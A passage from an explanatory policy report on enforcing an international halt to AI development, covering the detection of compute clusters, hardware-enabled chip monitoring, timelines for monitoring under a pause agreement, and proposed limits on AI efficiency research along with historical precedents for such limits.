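An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most consumer computers, according to MIRI. The limit would reach a computer with a tenth of an H100's power after about 4.6 years. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try.

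Finding small clusters is hard long before that. They expect intelligence agencies to find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult to find. Their proposed limit of 16 is far below 100. They therefore rely partly on sales records, whistleblowers and mandatory reporting, and accept that some chips will go undetected.

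A developer might also link many small clusters over the internet. The draft counts chips as one cluster if they work together or have fast enough connections, but inspectors would have to notice that the clusters were linked. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual traffic, though skilled developers might disguise it.

Chips with built-in meters to report their use would make monitoring cheaper, but Ansari finds that the mechanisms most useful for a treaty are the least developed. He cites an estimate that such chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That is five and a half to eight years in total, longer than the 4.2 years for which the cap in the first example holds. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues would put inspectors in data centres, and they hope that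 companies could retrofit existing chips within one or two years.

Monitoring has to be quick as well as accurate. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. At the start, the second country would need 12 months of secret work to reach the leader's frozen level. If both keep adding chips during the pause, after two years it would need only 5.7 months. Each side therefore has to watch the other more closely to catch cheating in time, and in the model the burden of monitoring outweighs the agreement's value to them after about 19 months.

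Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to almost 32 months. Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project for a pause from 2035 to 2040, would need 60 months. Gan's numbers depend on invented values for each country's gains and losses, so the exact dates mean little. But the reason the window shrinks is general, and better algorithms would shrink it further. MIRI's draft could slow the growth in hardware, since it lets the council limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

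### Restricting research into efficiency

The third remedy is to slow algorithmic progress. MIRI's draft would restrict research that would greatly increase the general capabilities of AI or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required" to develop it. It would also restrict work on training across scattered clusters and on more efficient AI chips. The technical body would decide which topics researchers could study under supervision and which would be banned. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research.

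Scher and colleagues say such research restrictions are normally a bad idea, but they think a long halt is impossible without them. They worry about sudden jumps in efficiency as well as the steady yearly gains. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress at the usual rate. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that a cap would never affect it. Barnett also expects that governments would need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

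Restricting efficiency research could seriously hinder ordinary science. The draft exempts research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate models, if it does not advance general abilities. But efficient methods are rarely specific to one application. The optimizer AdamW, for example, can train both medical image classifiers and chatbots. The restrictions could also affect universities, which produced seven of the 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue. If much recent progress came from better training data, as Patel and Han found, regulators would also have to restrict research on how to filter and rewrite text.

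Enforcing the limits on research would depend on monitoring researchers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their jobs, reward whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Inspectors could also look for unapproved methods in the training runs they monitor. This might work for the leading companies, but about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with common hardware could escape notice, and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers.

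The precedents for restricting research are mixed. Since 1946, American law has treated certain nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment someone creates it, even outside government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this is constitutional. The United States also classed cryptography as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, yet failed to stop the RSA encryption algorithm from spreading. Secrecy is easier to enforce for nuclear weapons because they require rare materials as well as knowledge, whereas an efficient training method requires only chips, and fewer of them as the method improves.

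Supporters argue that even imperfect restrictions could slow progress. Past rates of progress come from a field in which thousands of people published their methods and built on one another's results. Scher and colleagues argue that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Without funding, publication and conferences, progress would probably slow a great deal even if some secret work continued. If it slowed from 3× to 1.5× a year, the cap in the first example would last 11 years instead of four.

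Secret state programmes are a harder problem, because a country that refuses to open its military data centres to inspectors would probably not open its classified research either. AI systems that can do research make restrictions on people even less effective, and METR tentatively credits such help with most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. Governments would then have to monitor what existing models do as well as the training of new ones. Barnett notes that a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train can run on a few.
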